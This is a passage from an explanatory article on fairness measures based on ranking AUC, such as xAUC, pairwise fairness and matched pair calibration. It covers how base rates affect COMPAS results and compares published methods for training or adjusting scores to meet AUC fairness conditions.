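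Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues say the equal-AUC argument fails because AUC cannot measure how well scores fit the true risks. In this example the fit is perfect, so poor fit is only one possible cause of a ranking disparity.

Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, give a similar example in which two groups have base rates of two-thirds and one-third, the scores are the true risks, and the ROC curves are identical. These scores violate equalised odds. They conclude that equalised odds is the wrong requirement for a risk score, because meeting it would make the predicted risks inaccurate. They consider a score fair if, in every group, it is about equally well calibrated and separates positives from negatives about equally well.

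The pattern in this example holds for calibrated scores whenever two groups have identical ROC curves but different base rates. The slope at each point of an ROC curve is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common a score is among positives as among negatives. A person's odds of being positive are the group's overall odds multiplied by this ratio, so at every point on the shared curve, the group with the higher base rate has higher calibrated scores. Unless prediction is perfect, the xAUC for that group's positives is above the common within-group AUC, and the xAUC for the other group's positives is below it.

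Unequal base rates need not produce a disparity when the ROC curves differ. If a model identified every positive in group B with certainty, B's scores would all be 0 or 1. If A's scores stayed at 0.8 and 0.4, both xAUCs would be 1.

An auditor can't tell from the xAUCs alone whether a disparity comes from base rates or from a fault in the scores. In the shifted-group example, the added point is an error if both groups have the same base rate and justified if the group's odds of abuse are 7.4 times the background's, but the xAUCs are the same either way.

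Checking calibration distinguishes the two cases. Suppose half of the background's comments are abusive. A background comment with a score of 1.5 then has a 73% chance of being abusive. If half of the group's comments are also abusive, a group comment with the same score has only a 27% chance. If the group's overall odds of abuse are instead 7.4 times the background's, the chance is 73% for both.

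Base rates could explain nearly all of the disparity in the COMPAS reanalysis. In ProPublica's counts, 48% of non-white defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Suppose a calibrated model has an AUC of 0.72 in both groups and ranks people by scores that follow normal distributions with equal spread, as in the shifted-group example. With those base rates, its xAUCs would be 0.61 and 0.81. Kallus and Zhou measured xAUCs of 0.604 and 0.813 for a model they found well calibrated in both groups.

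That calculation depends on arrest records, because ProPublica counted someone as a reoffender only after a new arrest. If the police are more likely to arrest Black people than white people for the same conduct, the recorded base rates exaggerate the difference in offending. A model could then be calibrated to arrests and still overstate Black defendants' risk of committing a crime.

Northpointe had accused ProPublica of neglecting base rates. ProPublica replied with likelihood ratios, which do not depend on them. A medium or high label was 2.23 times as common among white reoffenders as among other white defendants, and 1.61 times as common among Black reoffenders as among other Black defendants. ProPublica wrongly inferred that a flagged white defendant was more likely to reoffend than a flagged Black one. In its own data, 59% of flagged white defendants and 63% of flagged Black defendants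 reoffended. The label was stronger evidence of reoffending for white defendants, but their base rate was lower.

### Accurate rankings and fair shares

Kallus and Zhou recognise the problem with base rates. They say that calling an xAUC disparity unfair assumes that people with the same outcome should face similar risks of being ranked wrongly, whatever their group and however common the outcome is in it. Someone who accepts this assumption can object to the ranking of groups A and B even though the scores are accurate. A person in B who will develop a disease is less likely to be ranked above a healthy person in A than a person in A who will develop it is to be ranked above a healthy person in B. The person in B may not care that a difference in base rates causes this.

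Petersen and colleagues see a similar conflict when a score allocates scarce resources. If 100 people from each of groups A and B compete for 50 places in a prevention programme, ranking by risk gives every place to the half of A with a risk of 0.8. The programme then reaches 40 of the 100 people who would develop the disease. Another 40 are in group B, and none of them gets a place.

Petersen and colleagues discuss a requirement that each group's share of the places match its share of the people with the outcome. This would give 30 places to A and 20 to B, and the programme would reach 36 people who would develop the disease, rather than 40. Whether including group B justifies reaching four fewer people is a moral question that cannot be settled by calculating an AUC.

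Better information can sometimes reduce the conflict. Petersen and colleagues note that a model that scores everyone at their group's base rate is perfectly calibrated. In groups A and B, everyone would score 0.6 or 0.4. Both within-group AUCs would be 0.5, and the xAUCs would be 1 and 0, because the ranking depends only on group membership. Distinguishing higher-risk from lower-risk people within each group reduces the disparity from 1 to 0.326. A large xAUC disparity in a calibrated model can be a reason to look for more informative features.

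Kallus and Zhou present xAUC as a way to diagnose problems, and doubt that developers should always adjust scores to equalise it. To see how much distortion this would require, they applied an S-shaped function to the disadvantaged group's scores, which leaves the within-group AUCs unchanged. In the COMPAS data, the two xAUCs went from 0.604 and 0.813 to 0.724 and 0.716, while the overall AUC fell from 0.743 to 0.730. The overall AUC fell from 0.798 to 0.779 for German credit and from 0.905 to 0.902 for Adult, and rose by 0.001 for Framingham.

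The adjustment damages calibration as well as lowering overall AUC. With the function fitted to the COMPAS data, a Black defendant whose original score gives a 50% chance of not reoffending receives an adjusted score of 0.59, and one with a 70% chance receives 0.78. A judge who read the adjusted scores as probabilities would underestimate these defendants' risk of reoffending. The loss of calibration matters less if the scores only determine who is offered a service first.

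### Pairwise fairness in recommendation

Recommendation systems also rank without a threshold. A video service might score videos by how likely a viewer is to enjoy them and show the highest-scoring ones first. The groups can be categories of videos or of their creators. Viewers' attention is limited, so a creator whose videos rank too low loses an audience even if the service removes nothing.

Beutel and colleagues proposed a fairness measure for this setting in 2019, the same year as xAUC. As Cui and colleagues define it, pairwise ranking fairness requires that a random positive from each group has the same chance of outscoring a random negative from any group. This chance is the balanced variant xAUC¹. In the COMPAS reanalysis, it was 0.698 for one group and 0.781 for the other, so the model would fail the requirement.

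According to *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (2020), Beutel and colleagues also have a version restricted to pairs within a group, which amounts to comparing within-group AUCs. Cui and colleagues report that Beutel's team proved that calibration does not guarantee pairwise fairness. Groups A and B illustrate this. Their xAUC¹ values depend on the groups' relative sizes, but with equal sizes they are 0.82 for A and 0.65 for B.

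Researchers at Meta want a test that a difference in true value between groups would not trigger. Korevaar, McConnell and colleagues (2023), in *Matched Pair Calibration for Ranking Fairness*, argue that averaging over all items compares items that the system has good reason to rank far apart, which can disguise bias. They instead take pairs of items, one from the group and one from outside it, that compete for the same viewer and have almost the same score. In each pair the group's item has the slightly lower score. The measure is the average difference in outcome:

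$$\text{MPC} = \text{average of } (y_{\text{group}} - y_{\text{other}})$$

Here y is the outcome for an item, such as 1 if the viewer enjoyed the video and 0 otherwise. If the system values both groups correctly, items with nearly equal scores should do about equally well, and the average should be close to zero. An average clearly above zero means the system undervalues the group's items. Korevaar and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, slightly raising all the group's scores would then improve the recommendations by the system's own standard.

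The test resembles a check for calibration within groups, but it compares only items competing for the same viewer. Korevaar and colleagues argue that this matters because viewers differ. Pooling all viewers can make two groups of items look equally well calibrated even when the system ranks one group too low for the viewers who are shown both. In their simulation, an ordinary comparison of calibration misses this error.

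## Training and adjusting models to meet AUC fairness conditions

Developers can also use AUC measures to train a fairer model. They pick two AUCs that should be equal, then search for a model that ranks cases well and keeps the two close together. Or they can leave the model unchanged and adjust its scores afterwards.

### One form for all the measures

In *Learning Fair Scoring Functions*, Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon put these conditions into a single form. A developer chooses four sets of cases, S, T, S′ and T′, and requires that

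$$P(\text{random case of } S \text{ outscores random case of } T) = P(\text{random case of } S' \text{ outscores random case of } T')$$

For a group and its background, these choices give the measures from earlier sections:

| Condition | S over T | S′ over T′ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal within-group AUCs | Group positives over group negatives | Background positives over background negatives |
| Equal xAUCs | Group positives over background negatives | Background positives over group negatives |
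| Equal xAUC¹ | Group positives over all negatives | Background positives over all negatives |
| Equal xAUC⁰ | All positives over group negatives | All positives over background negatives |
| Positive average equality gap of zero | Group positives over all positives | Background positives over all positives |

Some choices of the four sets are unfair. For example, a condition could require a group's positives and negatives to outscore background negatives equally often, and a model that ranked the group well would fail it. Vogel and colleagues therefore accept a condition only if every score meets it whenever the two groups' positives are alike and their negatives are alike. They prove that the acceptable conditions are exactly those that combine five basic differences. One compares the two groups' negatives, one compares their positives, and three compare AUCs.

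The last three add up to the gap between the within-group AUCs:

$$A_{BB} - A_{GG} = (A_{BB} - A_{GB}) + (A_{GB} - A_{BG}) + (A_{BG} - A_{GG})$$

The first letter gives the positive's group and the second gives the negative's. In the shifted-group example, the three differences are −0.062, 0.223 and −0.161, which sum to zero. A model trained to equalise within-group AUCs could therefore keep the whole shift.

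Papers define BPSN AUC and BNSP AUC differently. Borkan and colleagues defined BPSN AUC by comparing background positives with the group's negatives. Vogel and colleagues compare all positives with the group's negatives, so their BPSN AUC is xAUC⁰, and their BNSP AUC is likewise xAUC¹. *Stochastic Methods for AUC Optimization subject to AUC-based Fairness Constraints* (Yao, Lin and Yang, 2023) makes the same change. In the shifted-group example, the original BPSN AUC is 0.760 whatever the group's share of the positives, while the newer version is 0.776 if the group has 10% of the positives and 0.841 if it has half.

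The papers also differ in that Vogel and colleagues require one measure to be the same for both groups, while Yao and colleagues limit the gap between a single group's BPSN and BNSP AUCs, which they require to be equal. If the group has the same share of the positives as of the negatives, this gap is the xAUC disparity multiplied by the background's share of the cases. In the shifted-group example, the gap is 0.201 when the group makes up 10% of the cases and 0.022 when it makes up 90%. A developer who allowed a gap of 0.05 would therefore accept the shifted model when the group makes up 90% of the cases.

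### What equal AUCs guarantee

An AUC is one minus an average FPR, so equal AUCs guarantee only equal averages. Vogel and colleagues prove that two continuous ROC curves with equal areas must meet somewhere between their end points. So if the groups have equal xAUC¹, some common threshold gives them the same TPR, and if they have equal xAUC⁰, some common threshold gives them the same FPR. Equal within-group AUCs guarantee less, because each group may need its own threshold to reach the point where the curves meet.

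The developer does not control where that point is. Vogel and colleagues give the example of a bank that lends to people whose scores exceed a threshold. People who would default have the same distribution of scores in both groups, and people who would repay have equal xAUC¹. At a threshold of 0.85, the bank rejects 30% of the people who would repay in one group and 60% in the other. These rates are equal only at a threshold of 0.72, where the bank would accept about a quarter of the people who would default.

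Groups X and Y from the earlier example meet every condition in the table except the last. Their civil comments score alike, so all four component AUCs are 0.921. Yet at an FPR of 1%, the model catches about twice as large a share of the abuse in group Y as in group X.

### Conditions at chosen points of the curve

A score that satisfied equalised odds would avoid this problem at every threshold, but Vogel and colleagues expect that requiring this in full would often ruin the ranking. They propose requiring it only at a few points that matter for the intended use. For false positives, the gap at level a is

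$$\Delta(a) = \text{FPR}_{G}(t_a) - a$$

where t_a is the common threshold that gives the background an FPR of a. The gap in TPR has the same form, with positives in place of negatives. In the shifted-group example, a threshold of 1.15 gives the background an FPR of 12.5% and the group one of 44%, so the gap at 1/8 is 31.5 points.

Keeping the gap between groups small at several points also limits it between those points, provided that the score distributions have no very flat or steep parts. This limit is loose: when the points are an eighth apart, it is at least 12.5 percentage points.

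To train a model, Vogel and colleagues maximise the overall AUC minus a penalty equal to the size of the gap multiplied by a number λ. They replace the count of correctly ordered pairs with a smooth function of the score differences, because a count changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient for training.

They compared three ways of training small neural networks. The first had no fairness condition, the second had an AUC condition, and the third limited the gaps in FPR and TPR at 1/8 and 1/4. The AUC condition was equal xAUC⁰ for COMPAS and equal xAUCs for the other two datasets below. The Bank data record which customers took out a term deposit, and the groups are customers aged 25 to 60 and everyone else. The last two columns show the gaps at thresholds where the reference group's rate is 25%:

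| Data and groups | Condition in training | Overall AUC | Difference between the two AUCs | FPR gap | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | None | 0.72 | 0.20 | 32 points | 29 points |
| COMPAS, race | AUC | 0.71 | 0.00 | 3 points | 6 points |
| COMPAS, race | Chosen points | 0.70 | 0.05 | 2 points | 0 points |
| Adult, sex | None | 0.91 | 0.16 | 36 points | 6 points |
| Adult, sex | AUC | 0.89 | 0.02 | 17 points | 14 points |
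| Adult, sex | Chosen points | 0.87 | 0.07 | 1 point | 2 points |
| Bank, age | None | 0.94 | 0.13 | 18 points | 4 points |
| Bank, age | AUC | 0.93 | 0.05 | 11 points | 37 points |
| Bank, age | Chosen points | 0.91 | 0.14 | 5 points | 21 points |

On COMPAS, without the AUC condition, a threshold that wrongly flagged 25% of non-African-American defendants who did not reoffend also wrongly flagged 57% of African-American defendants who did not reoffend. The condition removed nearly all of that gap and lowered the overall AUC by only 0.01.

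On the Adult data, the condition halved the FPR gap but more than doubled the TPR gap, because high-earning women now tended to score above high-earning men. On the Bank data, it cut the xAUC disparity from 0.13 to 0.05 but made the TPR gap nine times as large. A threshold that identified 25% of the depositors outside the 25–60 age range identified 62% of those within it.

Conditions at chosen points nearly eliminated the gaps in the COMPAS and Adult data. On the Bank data, they left a TPR gap of 21 points, much larger than with no condition. Each figure comes from a single test set without a margin of error, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

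### Raising the lowest of the four AUCs

Yang, Ko and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax AUC Fairness*, argue that developers should consider within-group and cross-group AUCs (xAUCs) together. As in the shifted-group example, a model can have equal within-group AUCs but unequal xAUCs.

Conversely, the xAUCs can be equal when the within-group AUCs differ. In the earlier example, people in group V have a true risk of 0.1 or 0.9, and people in group W have one of 0.4 or 0.6. A positive from V outscores a negative from W whenever the positive has the high score, and a positive from W outscores a negative from V whenever the negative has the low score. Each has a probability of 0.9, so the xAUCs are equal, but the within-group AUCs are 0.90 for V and 0.60 for W.

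Yang and colleagues argue that a score can be unfair even when the two within-group AUCs are equal and the two xAUCs are equal. Suppose an employer ranks job applicants with a score that has within-group AUCs of 80% and xAUCs of 60%. A qualified woman then outranks an unqualified woman 80% of the time but an unqualified man only 60% of the time. If most applicants are men, her place in the ranking depends mostly on the lower figure. The within-group AUCs can differ from the xAUCs in this way only with certain score distributions. If all the scores are normally distributed with the same spread, equal within-group AUCs and equal xAUCs imply that all four are the same.

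Yang and colleagues would ideally make all four AUCs equal, but they train the model to make the lowest as high as possible. They take this approach from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a just arrangement makes the worst-off people as well off as it can. Because the overall AUC is a weighted average of the four, they expect that raising the lowest will not reduce it much.

Their algorithm works as follows:

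1. Give each of the four kinds of pair a weight equal to its share of all pairs, as in ordinary AUC training.
2. Draw a small batch of cases that includes positives and negatives from both groups.
3. Measure how badly the model ranks each kind of pair, and adjust the model to reduce the weighted total.
4. Increase the weights of the kinds of pair that the model ranks worst, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
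5. Repeat from step 2 until the worst of the four results stops improving on separate validation data.

Yang and colleagues prove that the algorithm approaches a point where small changes to the model no longer improve the worst result, though this may not be the best possible model. Halving the permitted error multiplies the number of steps in their guarantee by 256.

They compared the method with an xAUC penalty like the one Vogel and colleagues used. The table shows averages over 25 runs. The ratio is the lowest of the four AUCs divided by the highest, so it is 1 when all four are equal. The Default data concern credit card customers who may miss a payment.

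| Data | Overall AUC, xAUC penalty | Ratio, xAUC penalty | Overall AUC, minimax | Ratio, minimax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.894 | 0.950 | 0.901 | 0.953 |
| Bank | 0.912 | 0.836 | 0.907 | 0.858 |
| COMPAS | 0.738 | 0.939 | 0.741 | 0.961 |
| Default | 0.763 | 0.952 | 0.767 | 0.968 |

The minimax method had a modestly higher ratio on all four datasets. On the Default data, the difference of 0.016 was smaller than the penalty method's standard deviation across runs, 0.024. Requiring all four AUCs to be equal gave ratios similar to the minimax method's but a much lower overall AUC.

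Compared with training for overall AUC alone, the minimax method kept over 99% of the overall AUC on the Adult and Bank datasets and slightly increased it on the other two datasets. Yang and colleagues started from the model already trained for overall AUC, which they acknowledge may explain the increase.

They also tested the two halves of the method separately on the Adult data. Training on the within-group AUCs alone reduced the within-group gap only slightly. Training on the cross-group AUCs alone brought the xAUCs close together but did not reliably reduce the within-group gap.

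### Faster training, and adjustment after training

AUC conditions are expensive to train with because they involve pairs. A dataset with 50,000 positives and 50,000 negatives contains 2.5 billion pairs. Yao and colleagues avoid going through them by using a squared penalty on the difference between two scores. For independent scores s and s′ from two sets, and a target difference c,

$$E\left[(s - s' - c)^2\right] = \text{Var}(s) + \text{Var}(s') + \left(E[s] - E[s'] - c\right)^2$$

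The average penalty depends only on the mean and variance of the scores in each set, which an algorithm can estimate from individual cases. The computation needed to go through the data then grows in proportion to the number of cases instead of its square. The model can also learn from cases that arrive one at a time.

Yao and colleagues maximise the overall AUC while keeping the difference between two chosen AUCs below a limit. They allow a wider range of conditions than Vogel and colleagues do. One of these conditions does not use the true labels and requires a random member of one group to outscore a random member of the other group half the time. When base rates differ, a score can satisfy equalised odds and still fail this condition.

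On three datasets, their method kept overall AUC higher than three existing methods did at the same level of fairness, except under very strict fairness limits. On the Bank data, it lost more overall AUC under strict limits, probably because the squared penalty approximates AUC poorly there.

A developer who cannot retrain a model can adjust its scores after training. Kallus and Zhou did this by applying an S-shaped function to one group's scores. xOrder, a method from Cui and colleagues, works directly on the ranking, keeping the order within each group and changing only how the two ordered lists are merged.

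Cui and colleagues merge two ranked lists of people, one from each group, and look for a combined ranking that balances overall AUC against the disparity between groups. Even if each list keeps its own order, two lists of 100 can be merged in about 9 × 10⁵⁸ ways, too many to check one by one. The method therefore treats each merge as a path across a grid, where a step in one direction takes the next person from the first list and a step in the other takes the next person from the second. It searches these paths with dynamic programming, which builds a long path from the best shorter ones. For new cases, it estimates adjusted scores by interpolation.

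If either group has at least 100 positives and 100 negatives, some combination has an xAUC disparity of no more than 0.01. This is true however badly the model ranks people within each group, because the adjustment leaves the within-group AUCs unchanged. For the same reason, xOrder cannot fix a bad ranking within a group. Like separate thresholds, xOrder requires knowing each person's group when using the score, which the law may forbid.

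Cui and colleagues tested xOrder on four standard datasets and two collections of patient records. They report low disparities and good overall AUCs on all six.

### When group labels are wrong

All of these methods require a group label for each training case. Survey respondents may hide their group for fear of discrimination, and the makers of image datasets often use software to guess people's sex or ethnicity. An AI-generated face may have no true sex or ethnicity to check the guess against.

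*Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) starts from the condition that none of the four AUCs may exceed the overall AUC. Because the overall AUC is their weighted average, all four must then be equal. Random ranking would also meet this condition, so Wu and colleagues maximise the overall AUC at the same time.

They prove that if a model meets the condition for the recorded groups, each AUC for the true groups can exceed the overall AUC by at most γ. If the errors do not change the groups' shares of the pairs, γ is at most the proportion of pairs in which at least one group label is wrong. If 2% of labels are wrong at random, about 4% of pairs are affected. If 10% are wrong, 19% of pairs are affected, and the guarantee then allows an excess of 0.19, which is larger than most of the disparities in this section.

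For more protection, Wu and colleagues require the condition to hold for every reweighting of the pairs within a distance γ of the recorded data. Only a perfect ranking could strictly meet this requirement, because the worst reweighting adds γ to each of the four AUCs, up to a maximum of 1, and four numbers cannot all be γ below their own average. The algorithm instead penalises violations, so it can reduce them without eliminating them.

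The table shows the largest difference between any of the four AUCs and the overall AUC, averaged over three runs, after Wu and colleagues randomly changed 10% or 50% of the group labels:

| Training method | Adult, 10% wrong | Adult, 50% wrong | Default, 10% wrong | Default, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall AUC only | 0.079 | 0.077 | 0.070 | 0.072 |
| xAUC penalty | 0.038 | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.028 |
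| Minimax | 0.035 | 0.038 | 0.030 | 0.027 |
| Wu and colleagues' method | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.019 | 0.024 |

Wu and colleagues' method had the smallest difference in every column. They also say that the older methods get worse as label errors increase, but the table shows little sign of this. When half of the labels in a two-group dataset are changed at random, the recorded group gives no information about the true one. Even then, all three fairness methods reduced the difference by at least half compared with training for overall AUC only. Much of their benefit in these tests must therefore come from something other than correct group labels in training.

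Wu and colleagues also trained models to detect deepfakes, which are fake videos of people. Using CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text, they estimated that 2% of the gender labels were wrong. They counted a label as wrong if the picture matched "a photo without a" followed by the group's name at least as well as "a photo of a" followed by that name.

On the Celeb-DF test set, one version of their detector had a largest AUC difference of 0.073, compared with 0.141 for the best existing method. Its overall AUC was slightly lower, at 0.711 compared with 0.721. When they trained a version that did not allow for wrong labels, the largest difference rose from 0.014 to 0.017 on one test set and from 0.014 to 0.029 on another. They have no equivalent way to estimate the number of wrong labels in tabular datasets such as Adult.

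### Equality by making one group worse off

A common objection to this kind of training is that it can equalise AUCs by ranking people in the better-served group less accurately. In the earlier example, scrambling some of group V's scores closed the 0.30 AUC gap between groups V and W. If the two groups are the same size, the scrambling also lowers the overall AUC from 0.825 to 0.60.

Whether a penalty rewards scrambling the score depends on λ. With λ = 1, the original score has a penalized value of 0.825 − 0.30 = 0.525 and the scrambled one has 0.60, so a developer who followed the formula would choose the scrambled score. With λ = 0.25, the original has the higher value, 0.75. Vogel and colleagues considered values of λ up to 10 but used 0.25 or 0.5 in their experiments with real data.

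A limit on the gap, like the one Yao and colleagues use, can have the same effect. No model can rank W's members better with the available information, so a limit of 0.05 would require reducing V's AUC to 0.65 or less. Yao and colleagues let developers choose the limit because a perfectly fair model may predict poorly.

Yang and colleagues reply that the minimax approach does no unnecessary harm, because making a better-served group worse off does not raise the lowest AUC. This is only partly reassuring, since the lowest AUC is 0.60 for both the original and the scrambled scores, and the minimax goal therefore does not favour either. A developer would need a second rule, such as choosing the higher overall AUC when the lowest AUCs are equal.

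The approach can also make one group worse off to help another. Yang and colleagues created data in which one group's positives and negatives were hard to tell apart. Ordinary AUC training barely separated them, since it could achieve a high overall AUC from the other pairs. The minimax method separated them better but lowered the scores of the other group's positives. Yang and colleagues suggest this may be acceptable because those scores were already high. With a common threshold, the lower scores matter only if they cause the model to miss more of that group's positives.

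Overall AUC fell only slightly on real data, which suggests that the methods did not just randomize the rankings, but a small group could still have been harmed. The ratio of the lowest AUC to the highest does not rule out this harm, since the ratio can rise when the highest AUC falls. To see which groups gained or lost, a developer needs all four AUCs before and after training, along with each group's error rates at the threshold in use.
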